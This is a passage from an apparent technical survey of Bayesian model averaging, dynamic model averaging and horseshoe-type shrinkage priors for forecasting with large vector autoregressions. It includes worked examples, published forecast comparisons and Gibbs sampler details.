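where c_j is the squared posterior mean of the coefficient, given inclusion, times the variance of the predictor. Each predictor contributes separately. Including it costs (1 − p_j)² and excluding it costs p_j², so inclusion is better when p_j is above one half. For the coefficient with p_j = 0.69, exclusion costs about five times as much as inclusion.

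The most probable model can differ from the median model. Suppose the model with no predictors has probability 0.40, the model with only A has 0.25, the model with A and B has 0.20, and the model with A and C has 0.15. The most probable model is empty, but A has an inclusion probability of 0.60, so the median model contains only A. If the three predictors have equal c_j, the empty model's excess error is nearly twice the median model's. The most probable model and the median model are the same whenever one model has a probability above one half.

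The median model is also much easier to find by simulation. Barbieri and Berger point out that it requires only the share of draws that include each predictor, while finding the most probable model requires accurate visit frequencies for an enormous number of models.

The median model can be a poor choice when predictors are highly correlated, as lags of economic series often are. If two nearly identical interest rates each appear alone in a model with probability 0.45, and the empty model has probability 0.10, neither rate's inclusion probability reaches one half. The median model then drops both, although the probability that one of them belongs is 0.90. Either single-rate model would be better, and averaging avoids the problem because the two models make almost the same forecast.

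### Evidence on inflation and economic activity

Economists had found that an equal-weighted average of many simple inflation forecasts was hard to beat, so posterior weights should be judged by whether they improve on equal ones. Wright compared the two on quarterly US data from 1960 to 2003 in *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging* (Federal Reserve working paper, 2003; revised version in the *Journal of Forecasting*, 2009). He used 93 models, each with a constant, past inflation and one other predictor. The models have equal prior probability, and each forecasts with least-squares coefficients, so the prior for the coefficients affects only the weights.

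The table gives mean squared errors for four-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1971 on, divided by those of an autoregression (a model that uses only past inflation). v/s² is the slab variance divided by the squared standard error. As this ratio approaches zero, the posterior weights become equal.

| Inflation measure | Equal weights | v/s² = 2 | v/s² = 5 | v/s² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.800 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.705 |
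| Consumer prices, core | 0.809 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.710 |
| GDP deflator | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.753 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Averaging with equal weights gives most of the gain. It cuts the squared error for consumer prices by 20%, and posterior weights with v/s² = 5 cut it by another 5.5 points. That extra gain appears both before and after 1987. One quarter ahead, however, posterior weights barely improve on equal ones, and with v/s² = 20 the error for core inflation is 5% larger than the autoregression's. Wright prefers ratios of 2 to 5 overall, but he chose that range after seeing the results. He reports that in a parallel study of exchange rates, averaging over all combinations of predictors did no better than averaging over single-predictor models.

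Faust, Gilchrist and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Spreads as Predictors of Real-Time Economic Activity*, used the same kind of average to forecast output, investment and employment. They averaged over 134 models with one added predictor each and a 135th with none. Twenty of the predictors are credit spreads, the extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds with the same payments, for bonds grouped by default risk and maturity. They set v/s² to 4, as in the one-coefficient example, and made forecasts from 1992 to 2011 with the data available at each date.

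Four quarters ahead, the root mean squared error for GDP growth was 0.87 times that of an autoregression, equivalent to a squared-error ratio of 0.76. Without the 20 spreads, the root mean squared error ratio was 0.99. For unemployment the corresponding ratios were 0.88 and 1.04, and for consumption averaging did not help with or without the spreads. Averaging over more than a hundred other indicators therefore achieved almost nothing on its own, and the benefit came from the weights moving to the useful predictors. This happened slowly. The spreads had very little weight in the 1990s, gained much more after the 2001 recession, and had most of it by 2011. Earlier research had found that these spreads predicted employment and industrial production, so they were included partly with hindsight. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces the problem of data mining but does not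 remove it.

### Dynamic model averaging

Ordinary posterior weights assume that one model is right for the whole sample, so evidence from 1965 counts as much as evidence from last year. Dynamic model averaging discounts the older evidence. In 2010 Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, proposed it for predicting the thickness of metal strip as it leaves a rolling mill. The method repeats three steps:

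1. Raise each model's latest weight to a power α slightly below 1, such as 0.99, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Forecast the next value with the weighted average.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by the density that the model's forecast gave to it, and rescale again.

Suppose two models have weights of 0.90 and 0.10. With α = 0.99, the first step changes them to 0.898 and 0.102. If the second model then assigns the outcome four times the density the first does, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31.

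The effect of α is tiny in one quarter but accumulates, because the first step each quarter multiplies the log odds between two models by α. If two models perform equally well for five years, initial odds of 22,000 to 1 fall to about 3,600 to 1 with α = 0.99 and to 36 to 1 with α = 0.95. A model that did badly decades ago can therefore recover quickly when α = 0.95. With α = 1 and constant coefficients, the method is ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

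Within each model, a second forgetting factor lets the coefficients drift. Before every forecast, the method divides the variance of the coefficients by that factor, which gives older observations less weight. The updates are all simple formulas that need no simulation. Specifying a probability of switching from each model to every other would instead require 268 million probabilities for 14 predictors.

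For the rolling mill, Raftery and colleagues averaged 17 models with both factors set to 0.99. In the unstable first stretch of the strip, the mean squared error was 11% lower than that of the best of the three models engineers had used before. After that stretch, the two errors were practically the same.

Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied the method to quarterly US inflation. They used the data available at each date, averaged over all 16,384 combinations of 14 predictors, and evaluated forecasts from 1970 to 2008. The table shows squared errors for the GDP deflator relative to an autoregression, and the total log predictive score one quarter ahead.

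| Method | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | Log score, 1 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging (no forgetting) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −49.9 |
| Only the weights forget, α = 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −46.7 |
| Weights and coefficients forget, both 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.64 | −45.6 |
| Weights and coefficients forget, both 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.54 | −59.0 |
| Most probable model each quarter, both 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −37.0 |
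| Ordinary averaging, different coefficient prior | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −57.6 |
| One model with all predictors, drifting coefficients | 1.69 | 1.10 | 1.06 | −66.0 |

Forgetting improved the forecasts. Eight quarters ahead, most of the gain with a forgetting factor of 0.99 came from letting the model weights change rather than the coefficients. The most useful predictors changed over time. One quarter ahead, the Treasury bill rate was informative in the 1970s but abruptly lost its weight around 1980, and survey expectations of inflation dominated after the mid-1980s. At that horizon the average used no more than about three predictors, probably in part because the starting prior for the coefficients was very wide, with a variance of 100.

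The result in the sixth row weakens the case for forgetting. This row also uses ordinary averaging, but with a slab variance of T times the squared standard error and a different treatment of the error variance. Its squared error eight quarters ahead is lower than that of dynamic averaging at 0.99, so the details of the prior can evidently matter as much as the forgetting. For the consumption deflator, the other inflation measure, however, it did worse than dynamic averaging at all three horizons.

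Picking the most probable model each quarter, with both factors at 0.95, gave a much better log score than averaging. Koop and Korobilis suggest that selection can switch faster when conditions change. Averaging is optimal only if the weights are correct posterior probabilities, and weights that depend on a chosen α are approximations. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to choose 0.95 over 0.99.

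Koop and Korobilis also compared their forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff. With both factors at 0.99, their mean absolute error one quarter ahead was 0.80 times that of a random walk, compared with 0.91 for the staff. Four quarters ahead, the staff did better, at 0.84 compared with 0.94, and only the version at 0.95 matched the staff.

The method has to update every model every quarter, and each extra predictor doubles the number of models. Fourteen predictors are manageable, but the 84 coefficients in one equation of a 21-variable VAR are far too many.

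## Continuous shrinkage and the horseshoe prior

A continuous shrinkage prior replaces each coefficient's inclusion indicator with a scale that can take any positive value. The forecaster then estimates a single model that contains all the coefficients and shrinks each by a different amount, so the number of models no longer doubles with each extra coefficient.

### One global scale and many local scales

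Nearly all of these priors share one form, the global-local prior:

β_j | λ_j, τ ~ N(0, τ²λ_j²)

All the coefficients share the global scale τ, while each coefficient j has its own local scale λ_j. Both scales are unknown and have their own priors. A small τ pulls every coefficient towards zero, and a large λ_j offsets this pull for coefficient j. Suppose τ is 0.01 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A coefficient with λ_j = 1 has a prior standard deviation of 0.01, so the prior shrinks its estimate by 99%. With λ_j = 50, the prior standard deviation is 0.5, and the prior shrinks the estimate by only 4%. Polson and Scott named their paper on these priors *Shrink Globally, Act Locally* after this idea.

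Piironen and Vehtari (2017) point out in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* that the spike-and-slab prior has the same global-local form when its spike is exactly zero. Its local scale λ_j can only be 0 or 1, and the slab's standard deviation takes the place of τ. A global-local prior estimates λ_j from the data, whereas the Minnesota prior sets its variances by a fixed rule.

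### The horseshoe

Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, gave each local scale a half-Cauchy distribution. This is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, which has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. Its density is

f(λ_j) = 2 / [π(1 + λ_j²)], for λ_j > 0

The half-Cauchy prior on each local scale puts half of its probability below 1, about 6% below 0.1 and another 6% above 10. Very small and very large local scales are therefore both quite common. The global scale also has a half-Cauchy prior, so the horseshoe has no constants that the user must choose.

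In the one-coefficient formula κ = s²/(v + s²), the prior variance v is now τ²λ_j². If τ = 1 and the error variance s² is also 1, the factor becomes

κ_j = 1/(1 + λ_j²)

A local scale of 0.1 gives κ_j = 0.99, which is almost complete shrinkage. A local scale of 1 gives 0.5, and a local scale of 10 gives 0.01, which leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

Since λ_j is random, κ_j is random too, and its distribution follows from a change of variables. Solving for the local scale gives λ_j = √((1 − κ_j)/κ_j), whose derivative with respect to κ_j has the absolute value ½·κ_j^(−3/2)·(1 − κ_j)^(−1/2). Because 1 + λ_j² equals 1/κ_j, the half-Cauchy density is simply 2κ_j/π. Multiplying the two gives

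f(κ_j) = (1/π) · κ_j^(−1/2) · (1 − κ_j)^(−1/2)

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is lowest at one half and rises without limit towards 0 and 1, so its plot looks like a horseshoe, which gives the prior its name. About 20% of the probability lies below κ_j = 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, so under this prior we expect some coefficients to be nearly all signal and others nearly all noise. A third of the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so intermediate values remain plausible.

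### Comparison with ridge and the Bayesian lasso

Ridge regression is the simplest form of continuous shrinkage. In Bayesian terms, it fixes every λ_j at 1, so κ is the same for all coefficients whose estimates are equally precise.

The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Its estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall exponentially. Park and Casella (2008) studied the full posterior instead, an approach they called the Bayesian lasso. They wrote the Laplace distribution as a normal distribution whose variance has an exponential distribution, so the Bayesian lasso uses a global-local prior in which λ_j² is exponential.

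The table shows the posterior mean for estimates of different sizes, each with a standard error of 1. In the three columns with τ = 1, the local variance λ_j² is fixed at 1 for ridge, exponential with mean 1 for the Bayesian lasso, and the square of a half-Cauchy variable for the horseshoe.

| Estimate | Ridge, τ = 1 | Bayesian lasso, τ = 1 | Horseshoe, τ = 1 | Horseshoe, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
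| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.66 | 2.21 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.59 | 4.58 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.59 | 9.80 | 9.8 |

With τ = 1, the Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe shrink small estimates almost identically but differ on large ones. The Bayesian lasso subtracts about 1.4 from any large estimate, while the horseshoe subtracts 0.4 from an estimate of 5 and only 0.2 from an estimate of 10.

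The difference grows when most coefficients are zero, because the global scale τ must then be small. With τ = 0.1, the horseshoe shrinks an estimate of 1 to 0.07 but leaves an estimate of 5 at about 4.5. The Bayesian lasso with the same τ would shrink the estimate of 5 to 0.06. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a compromise that the Laplace prior forces, because any single value of τ either leaves too much noise or removes too much signal.

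They tested the consequences on simulated data. Each true value was zero with some probability and otherwise came from a Student-t distribution, and each observation was the true value plus noise with variance 1. The table gives the total squared error of four estimators, averaged over 500 data sets. The spike-and-slab estimator combined an exact-zero spike with a Laplace slab and estimated its settings from the data.

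| True values | No shrinkage | Laplace prior | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% non-zero, heavy tails | 250 | 171 | 32 | 32 |
| 20% non-zero, heavy tails | 249 | 237 | 111 | 94 |
| 50% non-zero, heavy tails | 252 | 247 | 417 | 178 |
| 50% non-zero, lighter tails | 251 | 235 | 442 | 244 |

The horseshoe matched the spike-and-slab estimator in the sparsest case, and its performance did not deteriorate sharply when half the values were non-zero. It had almost no advantage over no shrinkage in the last row, where many values are moderate and few are extreme. The Laplace prior did slightly better there, and another continuous prior reached 178 when the best of its many settings was picked afterwards. These simulations have one observation per coefficient and no correlation between predictors, so the estimation problem is much easier than in a VAR.

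### Density at zero and heavy tails

Two features of the prior for β_j, after averaging over the local scale, explain the table of posterior means. The prior's density at zero determines how strongly it can shrink noise, and how slowly its tails fall determines whether large coefficients escape shrinkage.

The horseshoe density grows to infinity as β approaches zero, but slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/|β|. With τ = 1 it is about 1.2 at β = 0.01 and 2.4 at β = 0.0001. The density of the Laplace prior in the table never exceeds 0.71. In the tails the horseshoe density falls as 1/β², so increasing β from 5 to 10 divides it by about four, while dividing the Laplace density by about 1,200.

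The link between tails and shrinkage is exact. For a standard error of 1, Carvalho and colleagues show that

posterior mean = b + (d/db) log m(b)

where m(b) is the density of the estimate b, averaged over the prior. Its logarithm slopes downwards for positive b, and the slope is the amount of shrinkage. For a normal prior the slope steepens in proportion to b, so shrinkage is a constant fraction. For a Laplace prior it levels off at √2/τ, the constant 1.4 in the table. If m(b) falls as 1/b², its logarithm has a slope of −2/b, which fades to nothing as b grows. That gives the 0.4 and 0.2 that the horseshoe subtracts at 5 and 10.

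### Normal-gamma, Dirichlet-Laplace and R2D2

Three of the many other global-local priors appear often in work on VARs. Each has a parameter a, and lowering a increases the density at zero.

The normal-gamma prior gives λ_j² a gamma distribution with shape a. *Inference with normal-gamma prior distributions in regression problems* (Griffin and Brown, 2010) presents it as a generalization of the Bayesian lasso, which is the case a = 1. Choosing a below 1/2 makes the coefficient's prior density infinite at zero, but the tails still fall roughly exponentially.

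Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2014), in *Dirichlet-Laplace priors for optimal shrinkage*, argue that a shrinkage prior should be judged on all the coefficients jointly, as well as one at a time. If 84 coefficients have independent N(0, 1) priors, zero is the most likely value of each, but the square root of the sum of their squares is almost certain to be close to √84, or about 9.2. The joint prior therefore practically rules out a model in which all the coefficients are small. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior gives β_j a Laplace distribution with scale φ_j·τ, where the shares φ_1, …, φ_K are positive and add up to 1. The shares have a Dirichlet distribution with parameter a, and a small a concentrates them on a few coefficients.

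Zhang, Reich and Bondell (2016), in *High Dimensional Linear Regression via the R2-D2 Shrinkage Prior*, start from a quantity about which a forecaster may actually have an opinion, the share of variance that the predictors explain. If the predictors have unit variance, and W is the sum of the coefficients' prior variances divided by the error variance σ², then

R² = W/(W + 1)

A beta prior on R² therefore implies a prior for W, and a Dirichlet distribution splits W among the coefficients. If a forecaster expects 84 predictors to explain a third of the variance, W is 0.5. An equal split would give each coefficient a prior standard deviation of 0.077σ. A small value of a makes the split very unequal.

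Gruber and Kastner compare the priors for a fixed global scale. The table gives each density's rate of change for positive β, where h is a positive constant that differs between rows.

| Prior | Density near zero | Density in the tails falls roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge (normal) | finite | exp(−h·β²) |
| Bayesian lasso | finite | exp(−h·β) |
| Normal-gamma, a below 1/2 | grows as 1/β^(1−2a) | exp(−h·β) |
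| R2D2, a below 1/2 | grows as 1/β^(1−2a) | exp(−h·β^(2/3)) |
| Dirichlet-Laplace, a below 1 | grows as 1/β^(1−a) | exp(−h·β^(1/2)) |
| Horseshoe | grows as log(1/β) | 1/β² |

The horseshoe has the heaviest tails and the mildest peak of the four priors that are infinite at zero. Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that R2D2 can have heavier tails than the horseshoe. Gruber and Kastner attribute the disagreement to the global scale, which the R2D2 result averages over and the results for the competing priors hold fixed. The comparison at a fixed scale seems more useful for forecasting, because many coefficients share the global scale and the data are usually quite informative about it.

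Gruber and Kastner also simulated vectors of 1,000 coefficients from each prior and measured their sparseness on a scale from 0, when all coefficients have the same absolute value, to 1, when only one differs from zero. Normal priors with a common variance scored 0.21 and the horseshoe 0.89. When they set a to make each prior's peak at zero comparable to the horseshoe's, the scores were 0.51 for Dirichlet-Laplace, 0.45 for R2D2 and 0.37 for normal-gamma. With a close to zero, all three scored at least 0.98. So for these three priors, a largely determines how sparse the model is.

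In R2D2, Zhang and colleagues gave the coefficients a Laplace distribution, but *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) follows newer advice and uses a normal one. *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2* (2024) criticizes the Dirichlet split because a larger share for one coefficient always goes with smaller expected shares for the rest. The paper instead uses a logistic-normal distribution, which allows shares to rise together, and reports better out-of-sample predictions than with R2D2. Shares could plausibly rise together in a VAR, where a useful series may be useful at several lags.

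### What the global scale implies about sparsity

Carvalho and colleagues describe τ as the counterpart of the inclusion probability q. When most estimates look like noise, the posterior for τ moves towards zero, and every coefficient needs stronger evidence to avoid heavy shrinkage. They showed this by mixing ten true signals, of sizes 0.5 to 5, with growing numbers of noise observations. With 100 noise observations, a signal of size 3 had a posterior inclusion probability of 69% under a spike-and-slab prior, and the horseshoe kept 62% of the signal's size. With 5,000, both figures were 3%.

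A forecaster can choose q by guessing how many predictors matter, but a value of τ is harder to interpret. Piironen and Vehtari translate one into the other. They define the effective number of non-zero coefficients as

m_eff = Σ_j (1 − κ_j)

A coefficient that the prior leaves alone adds 1 to this sum, and one that it shrinks to nothing adds 0. Suppose the K predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance. With T observations, each estimate then has a standard error of σ/√T. Let g = τ√T/σ be the global scale measured in standard errors. The shrinkage factor is κ_j = 1/(1 + g²λ_j²), and for half-Cauchy local scales its prior mean is 1/(1 + g). The expected effective number is therefore

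E(m_eff) = K · g/(1 + g)

Setting this equal to a guess p₀ for the number of relevant predictors gives g = p₀/(K − p₀), or

τ₀ = p₀/(K − p₀) · σ/√T

The ratio p₀/(K − p₀) is also the prior odds of inclusion in a spike-and-slab prior with q = p₀/K, so the guess p₀ enters both kinds of prior in nearly the same way.

For 10 expected signals among 130 predictors and 600 observations, τ₀ is (10/120)·σ/24.5, or about 0.0034σ. Earlier default priors for τ were half-Cauchy with a scale of 1 or σ. The prior with scale σ puts half of its probability above τ = σ, and at that value the expected effective number of nonzero coefficients is 125 out of 130. A forecaster who uses this default, even as a neutral choice, therefore assumes that almost every predictor matters. The data can correct this assumption if they are informative about τ, but in one of Piironen and Vehtari's examples, with 54 observations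 and 1,536 predictors, the posterior for τ hardly differed from the prior.

The formula also shows that τ has to shrink as the sample grows. A fixed τ would imply more and more non-zero coefficients simply because the standard errors fall. In a simplified setting, the formula agrees with the near-optimal value that van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014) derived in *The Horseshoe Estimator*.

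Piironen and Vehtari recommend giving τ a half-Cauchy prior with scale τ₀ rather than a fixed value. In the example, fixing τ at τ₀ would hold the effective number of non-zero coefficients to about 10, give or take 2. The half-Cauchy prior leaves a 6% chance that τ is more than ten times τ₀, where the expected number is 59 or more. This protects against a bad guess but makes the estimates somewhat less accurate when the guess is good. In a simulation with 20 equal signals among 400 observations, fixing τ at the correct τ₀ gave clearly the smallest errors for strong signals. For signals of size 4, it was the worst choice, because some noise observations were just as large and took up part of the small number of non-zero coefficients that the prior allowed.

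They also used the formula to classify tumors in four sets of gene data, each with 54 to 102 patients and thousands of predictors. For the original horseshoe, every guess p₀ from 1 to the number of patients gave better predictions than a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, so a rough guess was evidently enough. VAR coefficients are correlated and have several natural groups, so forecasters may want a separate global scale for each group.

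### The regularized horseshoe

The horseshoe leaves very large estimates unshrunk, which is a drawback if an estimate is large only because the data contain little information about it. In a logistic regression where one predictor separates the two outcomes perfectly, for example, the posterior mean of its coefficient does not even exist under the horseshoe. Piironen and Vehtari's remedy is to put a limit c on the scale of any coefficient:

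β_j | λ_j, τ, c ~ N(0, τ²λ̃_j²), where λ̃_j² = c²λ_j² / (c² + τ²λ_j²)

Taking the reciprocal of the variance makes the effect easier to see:

1/(τ²λ̃_j²) = 1/(τ²λ_j²) + 1/c²

When τλ_j is much smaller than c, the first term dominates and the prior is the ordinary horseshoe. When τλ_j is much larger, the second term dominates and the prior is N(0, c²), a slab of width c. The shrinkage factor now cannot fall below s²/(s² + c²), its value for a coefficient in the slab of a spike-and-slab prior. With a standard error of 0.1 and c = 0.2, as in the earlier one-coefficient example, the prior shrinks every estimate by at least 20%.

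The original horseshoe resembles a spike-and-slab prior with an infinitely wide slab only in its shrinkage factors. The half-Cauchy distribution is proper, so the horseshoe does not exclude every coefficient, whereas an infinitely wide slab does.

Fixing c requires knowing how large a coefficient could reasonably be. Piironen and Vehtari usually prefer to give c² an inverse-gamma prior, which turns the slab into a Student-t distribution. On the gene data, the regularized version predicted slightly better than the original on one set, slightly worse on another and about equally well on the other two. Piironen and Vehtari suspect that their prior for c was too tight on the set where the regularized version did worse. Its clearer advantage was that posterior simulation ran into far fewer problems.

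### No coefficient is exactly zero

Since each local scale has a continuous distribution, the posterior probability that β_j equals zero is zero for any data. The horseshoe therefore gives no inclusion probabilities and no ranking of models. The nearest substitute is 1 − E(κ_j | data), the expected share of the estimate left after shrinkage, which *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) calls a pseudo posterior inclusion probability. Carvalho and colleagues classified a value as signal if this share was at least one half. In their simulations with ten true signals, the rule selected at most two noise observations, even when there were 10,000.

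For forecasting, they see little harm in having no coefficients that are exactly zero. A Bayesian model average has none either, and it usually forecasts better than a single selected model. Exact zeros matter more to someone who wants one short equation. Under the horseshoe, the GDP equation in Gruber and Kastner's VAR keeps all 84 coefficients, and choosing which to drop takes a separate step after estimation.

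## Computation: why continuous priors displaced indicators in large models

Much of the case for continuous priors in large models concerns computing time. In *Why won’t you cheat with me?*, a 2017 blog post, the statistician Dan Simpson grants that spike-and-slab models have excellent theoretical properties but calls them "basically useless from a computational point of view". Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and Mallick (2015), in *Fast sampling with Gaussian scale-mixture priors in high-dimensional regression*, name efficiency and simplicity as a major attraction of global-local priors. The argument runs as follows:

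1. A large VAR has far too many combinations of indicators for anyone to evaluate them all.
2. A simulation that changes one indicator at a time explores them slowly, because it must pass through poor models on the way from one good model to another.
3. Under a continuous prior, all the coefficients are jointly normal once the scales are fixed, so a simulation can draw them together.

The difficulty of sampling from a posterior depends on how quickly the simulation reaches the models or coefficient values that hold most of the probability. The number of possible models alone is a poor guide to this. The 1,764 coefficients of the 21-series VAR allow 2¹⁷⁶⁴ models, or about 10⁵³¹, but a Gibbs sampler doesn't try to visit them all, and a continuous posterior has infinitely many points.

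### Swapping two similar predictors

Suppose two interest rates, observed over 240 quarters, each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The error variance is also 1, and either rate, used alone, has an estimated coefficient of 0.5. The prior has an exact-zero spike, a slab variance of 1 and an inclusion probability of q = 0.05, which implies about four useful predictors out of 84. The model with only the first rate and the one with only the second have equal posterior probability, so a good simulation would spend equal time in each.

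A sampler that updates one indicator at a time, averaging over all the coefficients, can replace one rate with the other in two ways. It can drop the first rate and then add the second, but the model with neither rate is about 30 billion times less probable than either single-rate model. It can instead add the second rate before dropping the first. The Bayes factor for adding the second rate is 0.46 and the prior odds are 0.05, so the sampler adds it about once in 43 rounds, or about once in 430 with a slab variance of 100. With q = 0.5 and the original slab, it would add the rate in almost a third of rounds, so the sparse priors that suit large models also slow the simulation. Geweke's sampler is slower still because it holds the other coefficients at their current values. With the first rate's coefficient held at 0.5, the second rate has almost nothing left to explain.

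The problem comes from changing one indicator at a time, not from indicators themselves. A sampler that proposed exchanging the two rates in one step would avoid the intermediate model. *Bayesian Graphical Models for Structural Vector Autoregressive Processes*, by Ahelegbey, Billio and Casarin, points out that George, Sun and Ni's SSVS sampler for VARs updates one element at a time. The paper's indicator sampler, which updates several together, was more efficient in its simulations.

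Correlated predictors cause some trouble for the horseshoe too. If the first of two correlated rates currently has a large local scale and the second a small one, the joint draw of the coefficients keeps giving most of the effect to the first. But the scales can change gradually, so the simulation can shift the effect to the second rate without a sudden jump.

### The horseshoe Gibbs sampler

For the horseshoe, the obstacle to a simple Gibbs sampler is that the distribution of each λ_j, given its coefficient, has no standard form. Makalic and Schmidt (2015), in *A simple sampler for the horseshoe estimator*, remove the obstacle with auxiliary variables, extra unknowns that make the other draws easier. They use the inverse-gamma distribution IG(a, s), whose density at x is proportional to x^(−a−1)·exp(−s/x). Suppose that

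λ_j² | ν_j ~ IG(1/2, 1/ν_j) and ν_j ~ IG(1/2, 1)

Multiplying the two densities and integrating over ν_j gives a density for λ_j² proportional to

(λ_j²)^(−3/2) · ∫ ν^(−2) · exp{−(1 + 1/λ_j²)/ν} dν = (λ_j²)^(−1/2) / (1 + λ_j²)

Changing variables from λ_j² to λ_j multiplies this by 2λ_j and gives 2/(1 + λ_j²), which is the half-Cauchy density up to the constant 1/π. The same construction works for τ, with an auxiliary variable ξ.

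Let y hold the T observations of the outcome, X the K predictors and D the diagonal matrix of prior variances τ²λ_j². Each round of the sampler then has six steps:

1. Draw all K coefficients together from a normal distribution with covariance matrix P⁻¹ and mean P⁻¹X′y/σ², where P = X′X/σ² + D⁻¹.
2. Draw the error variance σ² from IG(T/2, S/2), where S is the sum of squared residuals.
3. Draw each λ_j² from IG(1, 1/ν_j + β_j²/(2τ²)).
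4. Draw each ν_j from IG(1, 1 + 1/λ_j²).
5. Draw τ² from IG((K + 1)/2, 1/ξ + ½·Σ_j β_j²/λ_j²).
6. Draw ξ from IG(1, 1 + 1/τ²).

Makalic and Schmidt also multiply the prior variance by σ², which slightly changes the formulas. The version here omits that factor to match the earlier definition of the horseshoe.

The scale draws take very little compute. A draw from IG(1, s) is s divided by an exponential random number with mean 1. *Geometric ergodicity of Gibbs samplers for the Horseshoe and its regularized variants* (2021) describes the trade-off as making 2K draws from standard distributions instead of K from a non-standard one.

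The horseshoe sampler lets a wrongly shrunk coefficient recover gradually. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 and τ is 0.01, but the current draw of β_j is 0.01. With ν_j = 1, a typical draw of λ_j is then about 1.5. If every later draw also takes a typical value, λ_j rises to about 11 over the next five rounds, and the prior then shrinks the estimate by less than half. SSVS with a spike standard deviation of 0.01, a slab standard deviation of 1 and q = 0.5 has no intermediate scales. It returns the same coefficient to the model with a probability of about 3% per round, which takes 33 rounds on average.

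These intermediate scales are the horseshoe's main computational advantage over SSVS, because SSVS also draws all the coefficients jointly, given its indicators. The advantage of joint normal draws applies in full only against priors with exact-zero spikes. *Sketching in Bayesian High Dimensional Regression With Big Data* (2021) likewise attributes the difficulty to priors that allow exact zeros, and describes it as arising with even a moderately large number of predictors.

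Makalic and Schmidt timed their program against an R package that uses slice sampling, a general method for non-standard distributions. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 predictors, their program took 35 seconds to produce 1,000 draws, and the package took 1,481 seconds. The package was faster with 10 predictors, and the programs were in different languages, so part of the gap may reflect the implementation. On a data set with ten predictors, some of them highly correlated, successive draws from their sampler were also less correlated.

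### Estimating a VAR one equation at a time

The first step of the sampler remains the bottleneck. The errors of different equations in a VAR are correlated, so the direct approach draws the coefficients of all equations from one normal distribution. With 21 equations of 84 coefficients each, this requires a Cholesky factorization, a kind of matrix square root, of a 1,764 × 1,764 matrix, repeated every round because the scales change. The work grows with the cube of the matrix size, so each joint draw takes on the order of 1,764³, or about 5.5 billion, operations. Drawing each equation's coefficients separately takes on the order of 21 × 84³, or about 12 million, which is 441 times fewer. The work grows with the sixth power of the number of series for the joint draw and with the fourth power for separate draws.

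Natural conjugate priors need no simulation because their posterior has a known formula. Gefang, Koop and Poon (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference in Large Vector Autoregressions with Hierarchical Shrinkage*, explain that these priors allowed researchers to estimate a VAR with 131 series in 2010, and contrast this with a 2018 study that relied on simulation and used 20 series. No such formula is available for the horseshoe, for SSVS, or for any model with stochastic volatility, meaning error variances that change randomly over time. The horseshoe is therefore easier to compute than indicators but harder than natural conjugate priors.

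In 2019 Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino published an algorithm that drew the coefficients one equation at a time. A VAR with two series shows how it worked:

y₁(t) = x(t)′B₁ + e₁(t)

y₂(t) = x(t)′B₂ + d·e₁(t) + e₂(t)

Here x(t) holds the lags, B₁ and B₂ are the coefficients of the two equations, the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, and d captures the correlation between the equations. The algorithm drew B₁ from the data on y₁ alone. It then calculated e₁, subtracted d·e₁ from y₂, and drew B₂ from the remainder.

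Bognanni (2022), in a comment on the 2019 article, proved that this procedure generally samples from the wrong distribution. The mistake becomes visible after replacing e₁ in the second equation by y₁ − x′B₁:

y₂(t) = x(t)′(B₂ − d·B₁) + d·y₁(t) + e₂(t)

The second series therefore also contains information about B₁, and the algorithm ignored that information. With a flat prior on B₂, this omission would be harmless, because B₂ could offset any change in B₁. A shrinkage prior prevents this by holding B₂ near zero, so the omission matters in the models forecasters wanted the algorithm for.

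In their corrigendum to the 2019 article, Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022) draw each equation's coefficients given those of all the other equations, using the data for that equation and every later one. If d = 1 and the two errors have equal variances, the second equation provides as much information about B₁, given B₂, as the first does. The corrected algorithm still scales with N⁴. The table gives their times for 10 draws on monthly US data with 13 lags.

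| Number of series | All equations jointly | One equation at a time, corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 13 |
| 40 | 1,182 seconds | 27 seconds | 43 |

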